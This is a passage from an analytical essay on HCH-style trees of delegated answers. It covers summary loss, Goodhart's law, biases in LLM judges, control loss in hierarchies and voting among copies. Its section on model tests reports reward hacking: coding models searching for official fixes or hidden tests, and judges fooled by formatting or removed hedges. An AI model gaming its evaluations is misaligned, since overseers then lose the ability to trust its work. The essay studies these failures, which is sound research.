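The example follows *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), where one agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered and another knows which type arrived. Chu and Shen also tested language models on a harder version that added capacity and temperature requirements. Combining the agents' probability estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, but the models got all 60 right when a fixed rule passed on the specifications themselves.

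Estimates alone are sometimes enough. In another of their tasks, three agents each had a sensor that was right 70 percent of the time about whether a machine was faulty. The sensors' errors were independent, so a simple formula could combine the agents' probabilities without losing information. Hugh can therefore safely ask for short estimates when each branch has separate evidence on the same question. Short estimates are dangerous when the meaning of one branch's evidence depends on what another branch found.

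No one can combine the two halves until their branches join, which in this case is at the root. Until then, every summary along each branch must include that branch's half. If the same parent had asked about both the detour and the school, he could have put the halves together before anyone left either one out.

### What copies can do about it

Hugh's copies can partly get around these limits because they share a background. A short message can convey more to another Hugh than to a stranger. If Hugh once worked on a bridge where the contractor hid the true cost, "like the bridge" may convey a suspicion that would otherwise take a page to explain. Silence can be informative too, because a parent knows what Hugh would normally mention. But shared memories can't supply what a child learned today and left out, and silence about pedestrians means little if the child never looked for them.

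Follow-up questions let the parent go back to the facts, so the chain of messages no longer limits what he can learn. They can also greatly reduce communication. Chu and Shen gave one agent a table of up to 64 yes-or-no entries and another agent the number of the entry it needed. With room for only 64 tokens, or pieces of words, the agents got all 100 cases right when the second agent first asked for its entry, and 74 right when the first agent had to send what it could without knowing the question.

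Asking first wasn't necessary when a compact code made the whole table fit, but the coded table could still be hard to use. With 1,024 entries in this form, a model that received the complete table answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and it got all 25 only when the researchers gave it eight times as much room to reason. A parent in HCH would have a similar difficulty if his children sent him everything in dense shorthand.

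Even in weak HCH, asking again costs little. What the parent lacks is a reason to ask "Does the detour pass a school?"

Pointers let a parent open the evidence behind an answer. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, tested how much this helps with eight small scheduling problems. A planning agent received short reports from specialists and proposed a schedule:

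| Procedure | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Planner alone | 5 of 8 |
| Second agent reviews the plan using the same reports | 5 of 8 |
| Second agent reviews the plan and can open the records | 8 of 8 |

The agent with access to the records opened 2.25 of them on average. Eight problems is a small sample, but the researchers also calculated that the planner and the first reviewer had already made the best decisions the reports allowed, so more thought about the same summaries couldn't have improved their chances. This is a problem for a tree that tries to catch omissions by adding copies to check the same answers.

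Ao and colleagues also show that two equally short and accurate reports can leave very different amounts of work. A specialist can report whether a particular provider is free, which may complete the schedule at once. Or the specialist can report whether any provider is free, which helps the planner decide whether to open the record. In one case with 128 tasks, the best plan had 44 specialists give the second kind of report and the rest give the first. The planner then had to open about 24 records on average, compared with at least 32 if all the specialists gave the same kind. So even identical copies may need different instructions about what to report. Ao and colleagues also proved that reports designed to give the best immediate answer can make the unresolved cases take far more work to finish, with no upper limit on the ratio.

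### Passing a text along a chain

Psychologists have studied repeated transmission since Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932). In his method, serial reproduction, one person reads a text and writes it down from memory, the next person does the same with that version, and so on. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, adapted this method to language models. They started with 20 human-written texts and ran chains of 50 steps, asking the models to rephrase each text, continue it, or take inspiration from it.

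The models often made different texts more alike in toxicity, positivity, difficulty or length. This effect was stronger when the instructions left more freedom, and stronger for toxicity than for length. Small biases that hardly matter in one answer can therefore accumulate over a chain of answers. In HCH, ten branches might all drift in the same direction.

Facts can disappear as well. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back again, up to 100 times. One news item was about a lorry driver fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. After 100 round trips through Thai, it was about a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. Translating through French did much less damage. In chains that mixed two models and passed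 through four other languages on each round, only about 5 percent of the text's claims still matched the original after ten rounds.

The models also lost facts when they only had to rephrase English text and preserve its full meaning. Stricter instructions reduced the loss, and so did making the models' output less random. With almost no randomness, translations through French lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stabilized.

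Stronger models lose far fewer facts. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed briefs containing twelve facts through six agents in a row, each of which saw only the previous message. With a strong model, at least 97 percent of the facts survived in every format tested, and all of them survived when the messages were in plain prose and the agents were told to keep every fact. With a very small model, between 61 and 82 percent survived. The strong model's accuracy hardly changed when each agent also had to analyze the brief before passing it on.

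Information can therefore be passed along without loss, and a careful Hugh could probably copy out twelve facts too. But Zeng's agents had room to repeat everything, while a parent in HCH must combine ten answers into one. Faithful copying also preserves mistakes. When Zeng replaced a name with a wrong one halfway along chains of the small model, the wrong name reached the end in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the format.

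Liu's (2026) experiment in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* is closer to HCH because its agents had to discover something and then summarize it. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, players had to learn from the brightness of some lamps how to set two dials. Eight agents running on the same model took turns playing one round, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. That was enough space for Liu to state all the rules of any game, and agents given Liu's note nearly always won.

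All six models learned less in a chain than when one agent played all eight rounds and remembered them. The chain usually ended up where the single agent had been after about four rounds. To find the cause, Liu varied what the agents and the writers of the notes could see. These are the average scores of GPT-6.1 Sol in rounds five to eight, on the ten games where it lost the most:

| What the agent had from earlier rounds | Score out of 5 |
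|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one round of play | 1.65 |
| An equally short note based on the record of all earlier rounds | 3.47 |
| The full record, without a note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of playing every round | 4.24 |

A fresh copy with the full record did as well as an agent that had played every round itself. This is encouraging for HCH, where every child is a fresh copy. Condensing the record into one short note caused some loss, but most of the loss came from summarizing summaries. A rule that only becomes visible over several rounds never got into the notes, because no writer had seen enough to recognize it and the observations that would have revealed it were gone. Longer notes helped, but asking writers to record their evidence or list open questions made little difference. Over all 56 games the loss was smaller: the ordinary chain averaged 3.77 and the single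 agent 4.41.

People may do better than Liu's agents. Liu mentions a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games, each leaving a message for the next player. The chains learned about as fast as individuals who could keep playing. But Liu's agents faced a new layout each round, so they couldn't just pass on a route that worked, and many of Liu's rules took more than one round to discover.

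Unlike the agents in Liu's chain, a parent in HCH can compare ten answers side by side and may see a pattern that no single child could. He still sees only what his children thought worth reporting. Liu recommends keeping the full record and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. Pointers would make this possible in a small tree. In the tree with five million pages, a parent near the top has time to follow only a few pointers, and he has to use the summaries to choose which ones.

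## Judging answers by their surface: Goodhart's law between levels

A parent who has time to open only a few of the records behind his children's answers has to judge most answers by how they look. He can see whether an answer is clear, gives figures, cites sources and sounds confident. Careful work usually has these features, so they are a reasonable guide until somebody relies on them too heavily.

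Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually quote a simpler version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Four ways a good sign can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Any of them could mislead Hugh when he assesses his children's answers.

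Suppose he asks ten copies how to spend the $20 million and takes the plan with the highest estimate of lives saved. Even if every estimate is honest, the highest is probably too high, because a plan can rank first by being good or by being overestimated. This is regressional Goodhart, and it affects every measure that isn't exact. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates won't all be the best players.

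In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. Hugh may notice that answers with five sources are usually better than answers with one, and so pick an answer with sixty. Nobody can read sixty studies in an hour, so the copy who wrote it must have listed references he never opened.

Hugh can also break the relationship himself, which is called causal Goodhart. The best answers he has seen discuss objections, because the copies who thought hard came across some. So he tells every copy to include three objections. Once every answer has three, he can no longer use them to tell who thought hard. Manheim and Garrabrant give a similar example of a teacher who trains students in test-taking, which makes their scores on one test a worse predictor of their scores on another.

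Adversarial Goodhart requires someone whose aims differ from the evaluator's. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, possibly untrue, about British officials in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras until people started breeding cobras to collect it. Similarly, a child who knew that Hugh counts sources, and who wanted his plan adopted regardless of its merits, would add more sources. An exact copy of Hugh has little reason to do this, but an algorithm that searches for the highest rating will add sources whenever doing so raises the rating.

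### Choosing the best of ten

The harm from regressional Goodhart depends on how well Hugh judges answers. Suppose the true quality of an answer, *Q*, follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Hugh gives the answer a score of *S* = *Q* + *N*, where *N* is his error. *N* is independent of *Q* and has the same standard deviation.

The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of ten answers scores about 2.18. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a score is real. With averages of zero, it is

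E[*Q* | *S* = *s*] = *s* × Var(*Q*) / (Var(*Q*) + Var(*N*))

Because quality and error vary equally here, the winner's true quality averages half its apparent quality, or about 1.09. That is much better than the average of 0 Hugh would get by picking at random, but below the 1.54 a perfect judge would average.

If Hugh knows how large his errors tend to be, he can correct for the exaggeration by halving every score. *Embedded Agency* suggests that, for this reason, regressional Goodhart may be the easiest kind to beat. But halving the scores doesn't change their order, so Hugh still picks the same answer, though with a more realistic opinion of it.

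Hugh's errors might have twice the standard deviation on a subject he barely knows. The winner would then score 3.44 on average, but its true quality would average only 0.69. When Hugh knows less about a subject, the winning answer looks better to him but is worse on average.

More judges can help if they make different mistakes. Averaging the scores of four judges with independent errors would raise the winner's true quality from 1.09 to about 1.38. Averaging scores from four copies of Hugh would help less because they share his blind spots, and if their errors were identical, the average would be no better than a single score.

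In this model, Hugh always does better with more answers to choose from. That can change if a few of his errors are enormous. Suppose that one answer in a thousand contains a mistake that he finds completely convincing, so that he gives it a score of 10 although its true quality is 0:

| Answers to choose from | Winner's score, ordinary errors only | Winner's true quality, ordinary errors only | Winner's true quality if one answer in 1,000 fools Hugh |
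|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The convincing mistake almost never turns up among ten answers, but with ten thousand, at least one copy has nearly always made it, and Hugh picks that answer. Here Hugh would do better with a hundred copies than with ten thousand, even though abundant labor is supposed to be one of HCH's great advantages.

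These numbers are invented, but the pattern is fairly general. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of the law. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in quality, a higher score goes with lower quality among the top-scoring options.

In an experiment, Gao and colleagues had used a large model's scores in place of human judgments of answers. They trained smaller models to predict the large model's preferences, then used them to choose among as many as 60,000 answers. As the number of answers grew, the true quality of the chosen answer, measured by the large model's score, rose and then fell. The formula above predicts a steady rise, so they concluded that either the errors had a different shape or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved.

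That was in 2022, with models from the GPT-3 series. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons between answers. They found that the gain is limited by how hard the system optimizes or by how many comparisons the judge learned from, whichever is the tighter limit. If the comparisons are the limit, the gain grows roughly with the square root of their logarithm, so developers would need about a trillion comparisons to double the gain possible with a thousand. Aouad and colleagues think the process resembles choosing among draws from a bell curve using noisy comparisons, which suggests that the best-of-ten model is a reasonable approximation.

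### Where the pressure comes from

In exact HCH nobody rewards the children, but some optimization still happens because parents choose among answers in the way just described. Unlike an employee guessing what will persuade the boss, a copy of Hugh knows which arguments Hugh finds satisfying and which figures he never checks. He may use this knowledge with good intentions. If he believes the junction plan is right and wants his parent to accept it, he will explain it in the way that would have convinced him, and his parent will miss any flaws in the explanation that they both tend to overlook.

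People who are trying to help can also drift toward seeking approval. A writer online describes giving feedback to a mentor who snapped her fingers whenever a remark was useful. The writer soon noticed an urge to earn snaps instead of saying true things. In weak HCH a child never learns how his parent reacted, so this drift can't happen during his working life. It could happen in strong HCH, where the two can talk. In a very large tree, a message might also reach the top because each person who reads it feels compelled to pass it on, whether or not it is true.

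The pressure to produce answers that look good is direct in max-HCH, where an algorithm searches for the answer that the parent will rate highest, and in any system that developers train on people's approval. In both cases, lessons from ordinary organizations apply again, because whoever does the work gains from a good rating.

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, collects cases in which organizations reward something other than what they want. Universities hope for good teaching but reward publications. Companies hope that employees will report bad news early but reward those who agree with the boss. An insurance company counted returned checks and letters of complaint to measure how accurately its staff paid surgical claims. Underpaid customers complained but overpaid ones usually kept quiet, so new employees soon learned the rule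 "When in doubt, pay it out!"

Kerr's explanation is partly that managers like simple, "objective" standards, and partly that some aspects of a job are much easier to see than others. Both apply to a parent in HCH. He notices when two answers contradict each other but not what both leave out. If he marked answers down for every contradiction, a child seeking high ratings would do well to be vague, since vague answers seldom contradict anything.

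*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks and an employer who pays according to signals that measure some tasks better than others. Paying more for one task draws attention away from the rest. The paper's leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. In 1989, one ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina went as far as giving students the test answers.

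The same thing can happen to a child in max-HCH with an hour to spend. Suppose a minute of checking facts improves the answer as much as a minute of improving the presentation, but the parent notices only half of the improvement in the facts. Each minute of checking then gets half as much credit as a minute spent on presentation. If neither activity has diminishing returns, the algorithm should spend the whole hour on presentation. If both do, it will check some facts, but too few.

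Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage and ignore measured performance. The harder the neglected tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the others should be. If worker and employer share an objective, no incentive pay is necessary. This is an argument for exact HCH, because Hugh's copies already want a good answer and rating them could only distract them.

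Designers can't fix max-HCH by giving all its children's answers the same rating, the equivalent of a fixed salary. A teacher on a fixed salary may still care whether the students learn, but the algorithm in max-HCH produces good answers only because it searches for a high rating. If all answers got the same rating, it would have no basis for choosing a good one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, even when the workers start out identical. That advice might be more useful to a designer, who could have a rating-seeking algorithm rank the junctions, because its parent can check the ranking, and ask an imitation of Hugh whether crashes are the right thing to count.

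### Telling expertise from imitation

Wentworth thinks interfaces are scarce partly because it is hard to tell who has done a good job on a specialized question without background in the subject. Hugh might ask two copies whether a lower speed limit on suburban roads would save lives, and give each a day to read the research. One reports that deaths fall by a fifth. The other reports that the studies are worthless, because cities tend to lower their limits after an unusually bad year, when deaths would probably have fallen anyway. Both answers are clear and cite sources. If Hugh knows little about statistics, he may well prefer the answer that gives a number.

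Hugh could ask another copy to decide between them, but that copy starts out knowing as little as he does, and Hugh must then judge whether a day was long enough for the copy to learn the difference. According to Wentworth, someone who can't distinguish real expertise from a prestigious imitation probably can't identify the people who can, so delegating the judgment repeats the problem. Philosophers call a similar difficulty the novice/expert problem. At least one has argued that we should stop trying to solve it and work on making people's trust in experts better founded.

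Shared values help with part of this. Many people who imitate expertise know that they are bluffing, but Hugh needn't suspect his copies of that. If he accepts the verdict of a copy who studied the question for a day, he accepts what he would have concluded after a day, which is good enough for many questions. But some subjects take years to learn, and a copy can sincerely mistake a day's reading for expertise.

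A widely read online essay about growing companies describes what happens when most of the judges are in this position. A company's chief executive can see whether it makes money, and the workers can see whether their widgets come out right. But with three layers of managers in between, those in the middle layer never talk to anyone who deals with a practical problem directly, so they have to judge one another by achievements that are easy to show. In one example, a manager at Google recommended a project to an employee because it was concrete and would look good for her career, without mentioning whether it would be useful. People who are good at looking good get promoted and then promote others like themselves, so each generation of managers cares less about the company's original purpose.

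The seven-level tree that read five million pages has a similar middle, with about 111,000 copies who mostly read other copies' answers. But these copies have no careers, and according to the essay, promotion is much of the reason the problem reinforces itself. Without promotion, the remaining problem is the large number of judges who are far from the facts.

Training could bring back something like promotion. If developers reinforce highly rated answers, the next round's assistants will give the kinds of answers that pleased the last round's judges. This concern applies more to systems trained on approval than to exact HCH.

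The essay is also fairly weak evidence, even about companies. Its author supports the argument with five anecdotes and admits that it is abstract. A reader with more than ten years in middle management replied that such managers do necessary work. The people who make a widget may want it blue because that's easier, while the marketing staff want it red and the shippers want it smaller. Somebody has to settle this, and it can't always be the chief executive. Parents in HCH do the same job whenever their children's answers conflict.

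### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Appearances matter much less when a parent can test the answer itself, as with a safe's combination or a mathematical proof. Few answers about traffic policy can be tested this way, but Hugh can often check part of one. He can ask for a pointer to the crash records behind a ranking and read a few. He can also ask a copy to find the worst flaw in a plan, since he may recognize a flaw he wouldn't have found himself. But if the objection depends on statistics he doesn't understand, he again has to judge by appearances.

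Spot checks affect honest copies differently from an algorithm that optimizes for a high rating. A copy of Hugh is already doing his best, so checking one answer in ten may correct that answer but won't make the other nine copies more careful. The check improves their answers only if it reveals a mistake that they are all likely to have made.

With max-HCH, spot checks can change every answer. Suppose a misleading answer earns a rating of 10 and the best honest answer earns 2. Hugh checks a fraction *c* of the answers and gives −100 to any misleading one he catches. On average, a misleading answer then earns

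10(1 − *c*) − 100*c*

This is less than 2 when *c* is greater than 8/110, or about 7 percent. Hugh can therefore make honest answers the better strategy everywhere by checking one answer in ten. If his checks catch only half of the misleading answers, he has to check twice as many. An answer containing the kind of mistake he finds completely convincing will pass every check by him or a copy of him.

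The results of experiments don't depend on what Hugh finds convincing. Collman asked Wentworth about a version of HCH in which the people work in a laboratory and can test a good share of their subquestions. Wentworth was much more optimistic about copies working together if they could run experiments. For example, a city could lower the speed limit on a randomly chosen half of its suburban roads and count the deaths. But with only about three deaths a year on those roads, the council would wait a long time for a clear result.

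### What tests of models have found

Developers increasingly use language models to judge the answers of other models, so a trained version of the tree might well have models as parents. Researchers have measured which surface features sway them. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five models pairs of answers that should have tied. In some pairs, the content was identical but one answer had formatting such as headings and lists. In others, one answer was nearly three times as long without being better. Each figure below is the share of pairs in which the model preferred the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other one:

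| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

People might also find formatted answers easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred the formatted answer 57 percent of the time, while four of the five models preferred it 73 to 97 percent of the time on the same pairs. Better judging procedures reduced the harm. One had the judge score five criteria and reason step by step, ran the comparison twice with the answers swapped, and declared a tie if the verdicts differed. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human ratings by 11.5 percentage points.

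Newer models are harder to fool. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, added irrelevant cues to answers, such as padding, made-up citations, an emotional tone, or a claim that 90 percent of people preferred one of the answers. They tested language models from 2024 and 2026, along with eight typed decision models, which return only a probability for each permitted verdict. All eight decision models were biased in at least three of the twelve tests. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 percent.

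The 2026 language models were less biased, but they cost 37 times as much to run, so anyone who has to judge a million answers will be tempted to use the cheaper kind of judge. Using one kind to check the other may not help much, since Lukassen and colleagues found that both tended to err on the same prompts.

Some judges also reward false confidence. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models, which score answers for use in training, on pairs of a good answer and a version altered to exploit the judge. On average, they scored the good answer higher in 68 to 84 percent of pairs. Some did far worse when the alteration removed hedges, the words that admit uncertainty, and one model scored the good answer higher in only 21 percent of those pairs. With a judge like that, a copy who honestly reports that rebuilding the junctions would prevent between 30 and 180 crashes would usually lose to one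 who says 100.

Programming ought to be a favorable case for evaluation, because a computer can run tests on the result. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that models exploited flaws in the evaluation at rates from 0 percent, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9 percent, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A low rate on one test isn't very reassuring, because *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted four types of loophole in 21 text games and found that a model's readiness to exploit one type didn't predict what it would do with another.

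*Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) found that nearly every frontier coding model tested, a group that didn't include OpenAI's GPT models, tried to find the answer to a hard programming problem instead of working it out. Some models searched the project's history for the official fix, recovered deleted data, or looked through the computer's files for hidden tests. The researchers believe that the models learned this in training environments where the answer was available, and kept trying after somebody had blocked access to it. The models did this mostly on the hardest problems, which are also the ones where people would most want a tree of helpers and where a parent is least able to judge the result.

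*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) suggests that models can learn a general habit of seeking reward, rather than just a few specific tricks that developers could remove one by one. The researchers trained models on documents describing a grader's preferences, varied those preferences to give the models different beliefs about what the grader rewards, and measured how much their behavior changed. Models that had already learned to exploit their evaluations changed more, although the documents never mentioned those exploits. A child that has learned to exploit its parent's evaluations may likewise look for whatever the parent rewards, including things the parent has never thought to check.

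## How losses and errors accumulate with depth

A child that looks for whatever its parent rewards can do damage even in a tree with two levels. Honest children do much less damage, but their small losses and mistakes compound with depth. If each level of a ten-level tree carries out nine tenths of what the level above intended, less than half of the root's intention reaches the bottom.

### Williamson's model

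Economists call this control loss. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used it to explain why firms don't grow without limit. A top executive can take in only so much, so he knows less about each part of a larger firm, and each added level puts another person between his orders and the work. Williamson drew on Bartlett's experiments, including one in which eighteen people copied a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous copy, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat. He said firms would lose some control even if everyone's objectives matched perfectly, so his argument also applies to copies of Hugh.

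In the form that van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, give it, the model has three main quantities:

- *s* is the span of control, the number of people each manager supervises.
- *n* is the number of levels.
- *α* is the share of a superior's intention that a subordinate carries out, between 0 and 1.

Only the bottom level produces anything. It has *s*<sup>*n*−1</sup> workers, and an order crosses *n* − 1 boundaries on its way to them, so a share *α*<sup>*n*−1</sup> of the top executive's intention survives. The firm's output is therefore

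*Q* = *θ*(*αs*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>

where *θ* is the output of a worker who does exactly what the top executive wants. With ten levels and nine boundaries, *α* = 0.9 leaves 39 percent of the intention and *α* = 0.99 leaves 91 percent.

The firm also has to pay everyone. A worker on the bottom level earns *w*<sub>0</sub>, and people on each higher level earn *β* times as much as those just below them. This makes the total wage bill almost exactly *w*<sub>0</sub>*s*<sup>*n*</sup>/(*s* − *β*). If each unit of output sells for *P* and costs *r* in materials and the like, then with *θ* = 1 the profit is

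(*P* − *r*)(*αs*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> − *w*<sub>0</sub>*s*<sup>*n*</sup>/(*s* − *β*)

Each added level multiplies the wage bill by about *s* but output by only *αs*, so wages eventually exceed revenue, however profitable the firm is when small.

Suppose each manager supervises ten people, *α* is 0.9, pay rises by half with each level, and a perfectly directed worker produces twice his wage after other costs. The amounts below are in units of one worker's wage:

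| Levels | Workers at the bottom | Value of output | Total wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,458 | 1,176 | 282 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 13,122 | 11,764 | 1,358 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 118,098 | 117,646 | 452 |
| 7 | 1,000,000 | 1,062,882 | 1,176,469 | −113,587 |

The best size for this firm is five levels. If *α* were 0.99, the best size would be 53 levels, with more workers than the Earth has atoms. The model implies a best size whenever *α* is less than 1, but that size could be far beyond any real firm.

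### Disputes about the limit

Calvo and Wellisz (1978) found that control loss may limit a firm's size if employees know when their managers are watching, but that the firm can have any number of levels if they can't tell. *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms* (Goubko and Mishin, 2008) mentions two other models, by Beckmann and by Qian, in which hierarchy doesn't stop a firm from growing.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject Calvo and Wellisz's result, citing a mathematical refutation from 1981. They also object that such models treat control as getting people to work hard, when a manager also has to direct the work. The second objection matters more for HCH, because the copy who counts crashes is already working hard, and watching him at unpredictable moments wouldn't make him count deaths.

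Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn are much gloomier than Williamson. They conjecture that every organization will eventually become uncontrollable, although they say that their simulation doesn't prove it. They simulated a very intelligent boss and an honest, obedient worker who exchange orders and information. Each message may lose a little accuracy at random. If the boss's picture of the work is slightly wrong, she asks slightly wrong questions, and the answers make her picture worse. In eight of ten runs of 100 periods, control collapsed suddenly and never recovered. The other two runs also collapsed when they were extended.

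The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that bad questions do disproportionate harm. In an earlier version, the quality of the worker's answers was proportional to the quality of the boss's questions, and no collapse occurred, but the researchers thought this unrealistic. The second is that the worker volunteers very little. In the program printed with the paper, a message can lose up to 2 percent of its accuracy, while the information the worker volunteers makes up only 0.3 percent. If he added 3 percent, the program's formula would repair each loss before the next one, and the spiral would never start. This is another reason for Hugh's copies to add a little information that nobody asked for. A spiral also has little time to develop in weak HCH, because no copy works for more than a day.

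Evidence from real firms is thin. Canbäck (2003), in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, studied 784 large American manufacturers and found that bureaucratic failures increase with size and reduce growth and profits. No American business at the time had more than a million employees or ten levels. When Canbäck separated the causes, weak incentives and out-of-touch management had clear effects, but the results for distorted communication were inconclusive. This is only weak support for Dai's view that conflicting interests cause most of the damage, because Canbäck measured distortion by counting a firm's levels, and a firm where messages are easily distorted may avoid adding levels.

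### When one wrong answer spoils the rest

In the ideal tree Hugh pays no wages, so nothing offsets the growth in output. As long as *αs* is greater than 1, each added level increases output, and no tree is too large. With ten subquestions per node, for example, useful output would double with every level even if each node carried out only a fifth of its parent's intention.

Williamson's model adds up what the workers produce, so it doesn't cover work in which one error spoils the whole result. A bakery that burns a tenth of its loaves can sell the others, but if one of the three figures in Hugh's junction calculation is wrong, the result is wrong. Goubko and Mishin criticize models of firms for ignoring this. They assume the opposite extreme, in which every worker makes a different part and the firm can finish only as many products as its slowest worker makes parts. Whether such a firm has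 a size limit depends on how fast the managers' costs rise, and Goubko and Mishin found both outcomes possible with reasonable numbers.

A tree of answers can be even less forgiving. Suppose there are five levels and three subquestions per node, which makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 nodes. Each copy is right 99 percent of the time, provided that the answers he receives are right, and the root's answer is right only if all 121 copies are. The chance of that is

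0.99<sup>121</sup> ≈ 0.30

So a tree of very reliable copies is wrong more often than not. This is a pessimistic case, because some mistakes don't matter and parents can catch others. If parents caught nine mistakes in ten, the tree would be right 89 percent of the time. But a similar tree with ten levels has 29,524 nodes, and it would almost certainly fail even if only one copy in a thousand made an uncaught mistake.

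EleutherAI, a research group, measured a decline of this kind in GPT-3, a language model from 2020. One task was to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. In a harder task, each function depended on several values of a simpler function, so the work branched into a tree of subproblems. GPT-3 listed the values required, computed them in separate queries and then combined them.

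| Depth | Nested, in steps | Nested, all at once | Branching, in parts | Branching, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% | 22% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0% |

Dividing the work helped at every depth, but accuracy fell quickly, especially when the task branched. If greater depth had only added more steps of the same difficulty, accuracy on the nested task would have fallen from 66 percent to about 44 and then 29. It fell further because GPT-3 also got a larger share of the steps wrong in longer expressions. GPT-3 was poor at arithmetic, so the exact figures matter little now, but a tree of people could have the same problem if questions near the top are harder than those near the bottom.

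### Letting copies vote

Engineers usually deal with unreliable parts by using several of them. Suppose Hugh gives every question in the 121-node tree to three copies, and only the majority's answer goes up. If the copies make mistakes independently, the majority is wrong only when at least two of the three are wrong:

3 × 0.01<sup>2</sup> × 0.99 + 0.01<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.0003

The tree's chance of success rises from 30 percent to 96. Larger trees need more votes, but not many more:

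| Copies voting on each question | Success with 121 questions | Success with 29,524 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Practically 0 |
| 3 | 96% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 75% |
| 7 | More than 99.9% | 99% |

This works in practice for at least one long task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked a small language model for one move per call, giving it only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. For each move, they sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. The system made all the moves without an error.

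If each answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one tempting wrong answer, the right one reaches a lead of *k* votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

With *p* = 0.99, a lead of three votes would give a million-step task about a 34 percent chance of success, and a lead of four would give it 99 percent. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues' model was more accurate than *p* = 0.99, so a lead of three was enough.

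They also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted to avoid shared mistakes, since these often came from a model whose reasoning had gone wrong. This changed the average error rate only slightly. But it considerably reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, although one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

This is the best evidence that a huge tree of fallible workers can be reliable. However, the researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and each step had exactly one right answer, which the model usually found. Copies of Hugh would be similarly protected from errors when adding up crash records, but not necessarily when deciding which records to add up.

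Voting is also harder when a question has many good answers. Christiano noticed that repeated rounds of amplification would make a system less reliable. He suggested having three copies discuss a decision, each propose an action, and then vote for every proposal they approve of. This works only if copies can recognize a good proposal that isn't their own. Suppose there are 99 good plans and one bad one, and each copy picks a plan at random. If copies with different good plans can't recognize each other's plans as good, voting can't reduce the chance of choosing the bad plan below 1 percent.

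### Copies that make the same mistake

The calculations so far assume that copies given the same question make errors independently. Identical copies are about the worst case for that assumption. If one copy misreads a figure because his attention wandered, two others will probably outvote him. But if he takes "safest" to mean "with fewest crashes" because that's how Hugh thinks about roads, the other two will agree with him.

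Both kinds of mistake can make a copy wrong 1 percent of the time, but voting helps with only one of them. In the 121-node tree, the results would be:

| Source of the mistakes | One copy per question | Three copies per question | Unlimited copies per question |
|---|---|---|---|
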